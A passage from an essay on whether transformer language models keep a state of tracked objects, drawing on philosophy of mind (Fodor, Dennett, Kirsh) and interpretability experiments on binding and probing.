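The extension to moving objects is not Henderson's own, since Henderson was writing about the structure of language. Its third premise is too broad. A printed copy of the story also determines where the peach is, but nobody would say that the printed copy keeps track of it. The second premise needs a qualification too, because the vectors determine the peach's new place only in combination with a rule for what swaps do, which is in the model's weights.

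On the record view, there is only a record of the text and a procedure for answering questions about it, and no other state. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, comes close to this view. (Klein archived the paper as an unsatisfactory draft but stands by the general argument.) Klein identifies a data format by the operations it supports and what they leave unchanged. A list, unlike a set, keeps its order when someone adds an item. A picture of a graph carries the same information as a graph but doesn't support the same operations. In a graph format, for instance, adding an edge also adds any missing nodes.

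Klein then asks which formats a decoder-only transformer can support, given that later text never changes the vectors at earlier positions. The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the vectors at "fish" are the same in both. Klein concludes that later words cannot attach to earlier structures, and that the model's vectors form at most a list, not a tree or a graph.

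Klein says the problem could be avoided if each later position carried the entire structure up to that point, but doubts that transformers can do this. The experiments on binding suggest that the later position can store less, by holding a pointer and leaving the rest in the cache. Programmers often build lists this way, by creating a new cell that points to the old list without altering it.

Klein's own standard also allows for a graph that the model doesn't store. The draft quotes a programming textbook's point that programmers can implement pairs, the simplest kind of structured data, with procedures alone. The procedures only have to combine two items and return the correct one when either is requested. A graph whose edges the model computes on request would meet this standard if the results were always consistent.

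Klein's positive account also keeps states. Klein suggests that a transformer uses parallel shortcuts to compute the series of states that some simple machine would pass through. For example, suppose a machine goes into state A when it reads 0 and state B when it reads 1, whatever state it was in before. Replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B gives its whole history at once.

### A balance that nobody has written down

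An account starts empty. Its ledger lists a deposit of 120, payments of 45 and 30, and a deposit of 10. The balance is 55, but nobody has written that number anywhere. A bookkeeper could have kept a running balance, writing 120, 75, 45 and 55 in turn, or could add up the list when someone asks. The result is the same:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + p_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad B_4 = 120 - 45 - 30 + 10 = 55$$

On the held-state view, only the bookkeeper who keeps a running balance is keeping track. On the implicit-state view, the balance persists because the ledger does. On the record view, there is a ledger and a method of addition, and the balance of 55 appears when someone adds up the entries.

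Separating the balance from anyone's knowledge of it resolves part of the disagreement. The account contains 55 whether or not anyone has added it up, but a bookkeeper who hasn't done the sum doesn't know this and might approve a payment of 60. The question about language models is like asking what the bookkeeper knows.

The text given to the model determines the peach's location but not the secret number in Huang and colleagues' game. Failing that game is therefore no evidence that a model can't keep track of the peach.

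Suppose next that the sum is slow to compute. The delay doesn't matter for a monthly statement, but it does at a cash machine, which has to approve or refuse a withdrawal within seconds. A transformer is similarly limited by the number of layers it has left. If working out the peach's location takes more layers than that, the location isn't available for the next word, even though the cache determines it. The model may still work it out by writing out steps before answering.

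Errors alone don't show that there is no state, since a wrong balance in the books is still a balance, but their pattern can help show whether there is one. If the bookkeeper with the running balance overlooks the payment of 30, the balance comes to 85 instead of 55, and every later balance is also too high by 30. Someone who recalculates from the entries each time might miss that payment today and include it tomorrow. An error that carries over unchanged therefore suggests a stored value, though not conclusively, since a person who always overlooks entries in red ink would also repeat the mistake.

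The hardest case for any claim about a state is a bookkeeper who uses different methods for different questions. Asked for the balance, this bookkeeper adds everything up and says 55. Asked whether the account can cover 60, the bookkeeper glances at the largest deposit, sees 120 and says yes. No balance fits both answers. To explain answers by a state $s$, one needs a single $s$ such that

$$\text{answer}(q) = g(q, s) \quad\text{for every question } q$$

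where $g$ is the right way to answer from that state. Different methods can satisfy this as long as they agree. If they all give correct answers, one value of $s$ fits everything, even if it isn't stored anywhere.

Language models do use different methods for different questions. In Bogdan and Lindsey's lists of characters, altering the information about Alice in Bob's tokens affected whether Qwen3-32B reported a conflict between neighbours, but hardly affected whether it reported a tall character. After such an edit, the two answers may not fit any single description of Alice. Someone who says the model "believes" Alice is tall should therefore specify which answers this belief affects.

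### The chess program's queen

Philosophers have long argued about whether a system can have a belief that it stores nowhere. The best-known example comes from Daniel Dennett's review of *The Language of Thought*, in which Jerry Fodor claimed that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage in full. A programmer criticised a rival's chess program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to an opponent, who could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that content. Dennett saw no reason to expect people's beliefs to match stored items any more directly.

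Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, relays the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how this could happen. The program might give priority to aggressive moves and to moves of its less valuable pieces. Early in the game, those pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the program tends to bring its queen out.

Fodor replied in 1987, in a chapter reprinted in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*. He accepted the example but distinguished rules from data. A rule can be implicit in the way a machine works, and some rules have to be, because a computer whose principles were only written down inside it would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard. But the program computes with the positions of the pieces, so it must represent them explicitly, a requirement Fodor summarized as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation."

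Fodor also had an answer for beliefs that people hold without having considered them. In the encyclopedia's example, most readers believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though they have probably never thought about it. For Fodor, such a belief is only a disposition to form a representation, and it causes nothing until the person forms that representation.

In the box story, the rule that a swap exchanges contents can stay implicit, like the rule about the queen. The peach's location is like the position of a chess piece, so it needs an explicit representation. On Fodor's terms, a model that assembles its answer only when asked has just a disposition to represent the location before then. Fodor's standard is stricter than the implicit-state view's but weaker than the held-state view's, because it requires the representation to be explicit only when it has its causal effect.

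The swap experiments are hard to judge by this standard. Oh and Demberg's model apparently outputs "sock" by locating the second object, without first recording that the sock is in Box R. If so, the original pairings and the swap cause the answer, and no belief about the sock's current location is involved. The vector at the last token reflects both the box in question and a pointer to the second object, so one could argue that it amounts to such a belief. Fodor's rule doesn't specify how much information a single vector must combine to count as one.

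Chandler also reports Dennett's 1982 distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit information. Information is explicit if a physical item represents it in the right place and there is a mechanism for reading that item. It is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. It is tacit if the system acts in accordance with it without storing it, as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic. In the ledger, the payments are explicit, the balance is implicit and the method of addition is tacit. In the box story, the original pairings and the swap are explicit, the peach's new location is implicit and the rule for swaps is tacit.

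Chandler doubts that implicit information can explain what a system does unless the system can derive it. The same requirement would repair the implicit-state view. The state would then include only what the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks can derive from the vectors, rather than everything the vectors determine. A printed story would no longer qualify, because paper can't derive anything from the text. But this version describes the same facts as the record view. The remaining question, whether to call a record with a reliable procedure a state, is largely a choice of words.

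People ordinarily call recall "memory" even when it takes some work at the time of asking. For example, under the heading "Memory as Inference", Hinton (1986) describes how people recall a person from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, even if part of the description is wrong.

### How cheap the answer has to be

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made explicitness depend on how much work it takes to use the information. In Chandler's account, Kirsh's limit is constant time, so the time needed to get the information must not grow with the amount of stored material. The last line of a running balance is explicit by this standard, because reading it takes one look however long the ledger is. If the ledger lists only $n$ payments, their sum is not explicit, because computing it takes $n-1$ additions.

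This test is strict. Chandler points out that interpreting a formula of standard logic doesn't take constant time either, so Fodor's mental sentences would probably fail too. *Explicitness with psychological ground*, a later paper on the same problem, treats explicitness as a matter of degree but still requires the information to have some structure.

What passes Kirsh's limit in a transformer depends on whether one counts layers or comparisons. Gemma 3 4B runs each token through 34 layers whether the story has 26 tokens or 26,000, so if one counts layers, anything it can answer without writing out steps would pass, including the result of a long chain of additions. If one counts comparisons, hardly anything passes, because even a simple search for a matching tag compares the query with every earlier key.

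A better measure is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. If nobody has touched a box, the model may need only one match of tags to find its contents. After a swap, it first has to find the right tag and then use it. A chain of $n$ dependent changes takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds if the changes are combined in pairs. By this measure, the peach's location is slightly less explicit after one swap than before it, and much less explicit after a hundred dependent swaps.

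### Two meanings of "distributed"

People who defend an implicit graph often say that the state is distributed, which can mean either that it is spread over the numbers in one vector or that it is spread over many tokens. In the ledger example, a balance of 55 is 110111 in binary. The balance is spread over six digits, but they are all in one place, so anyone who looks there can read it. The list of four payments spreads the balance over four places, and a person who looks at only one of them cannot work it out.

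The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a definition closer to the first meaning but more demanding. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he considered a representation distributed if it has superposition, meaning that the same resources represent several items at once. The encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* gives the example of a network in which one set of connection weights stores many associations between inputs and outputs. The matrix in linear attention is distributed in this sense because the same matrix holds every link between boxes and fruits.

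Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes two ways of representing features within a single vector. In composition, the vector combines independent features such as "red" and "square", while in superposition, features share the same numbers.

By van Gelder's standard, Henderson's set of vectors is not especially distributed, because each entity has its own vector. Removing the peach's vectors would leave the apple largely intact, whereas damaging a superposed memory tends to affect everything in it slightly. Evidence that features overlap within a vector therefore doesn't support the claim that a graph is spread over tokens.

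### Which tests each view calls for

The four tests of state also have different standards under each view. The tests are whether researchers can read the state out, whether the model uses it, whether it follows changes, and whether it is the same after different histories with the same outcome.

| Test | Held state | Implicit state | Record and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out | Must succeed before any question | Must succeed when the decoder compares tokens as attention does | Need succeed only after the question |
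| Use | Answers depend on the revised record | Answers depend on how the tokens match | Answers depend on the record of the text |
| Change | The record itself is up to date after each change | New tokens alter the result of the comparison | The answer changes |
| Same outcome | The records are equivalent | The comparisons give equivalent results | The answers agree if the procedure is reliable |

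Each view has to require that any differences between the vectors after two different histories don't affect later answers about the boxes. It can't require the vectors to be identical, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem all but rules that out.

Only the held-state view makes a strong prediction about what happens in the model before a question is asked. If patching a whole swap sentence changed later answers about every box, that would strongly support this view. It would also count against the record view as an account of that model, since the model would have built a full state before the question. The implicit-state view is compatible with either outcome, which makes it harder to test.

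### What a probe at one token can miss

Suppose a fruit's vector contains a tag $u$ and a box's vector contains a tag $v$. Each tag is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the fruit is in the box exactly when the tags match. A probe given only the fruit's vector can recover $u$, but $v$ is still equally likely to match or not, so any probe, however powerful, will be right half the time about whether the fruit is in the box.

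A linear probe given both vectors still can't fully determine whether the tags match. There are four combinations of tags, and no weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ with a cut-off gets more than three of them right. The product $uv$ gets all four right, since it is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Attention scores are sums of such products, so a head can detect the match directly even though the probes fail.

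Trained models are often easier to probe because a later token can read an earlier one and store the result, as the token for the drink did in the restaurant story. A probe is more likely to miss facts that result from a change. Tang and colleagues' probes at the last token could not locate most objects, which showed that no complete record was readable there, but the model may still have been able to answer about the other boxes.

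One remedy is to copy the text, add a question about a particular object and probe the tokens after the question. In Dokme and Heck's dialogues, supplying the name of a field made its value much easier to read. But the question also starts the computation, so a successful probe shows that the model can derive the fact, not that it had done so before the question.

Another remedy is a decoder that reads many tokens at once. But a powerful decoder may compute the relation itself, in which case its success doesn't show that the model had computed it. Researchers can limit the decoder to comparisons that a single attention head can make, and check that it does worse on the input vectors, which was not true of Liu's decoder. They can then patch several tokens together to test whether the model uses the relation the decoder found.

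These limits also affect anyone monitoring a model with a probe at its latest token. If the model assembles a fact only when the text requires it, the probe may not detect the fact before then.
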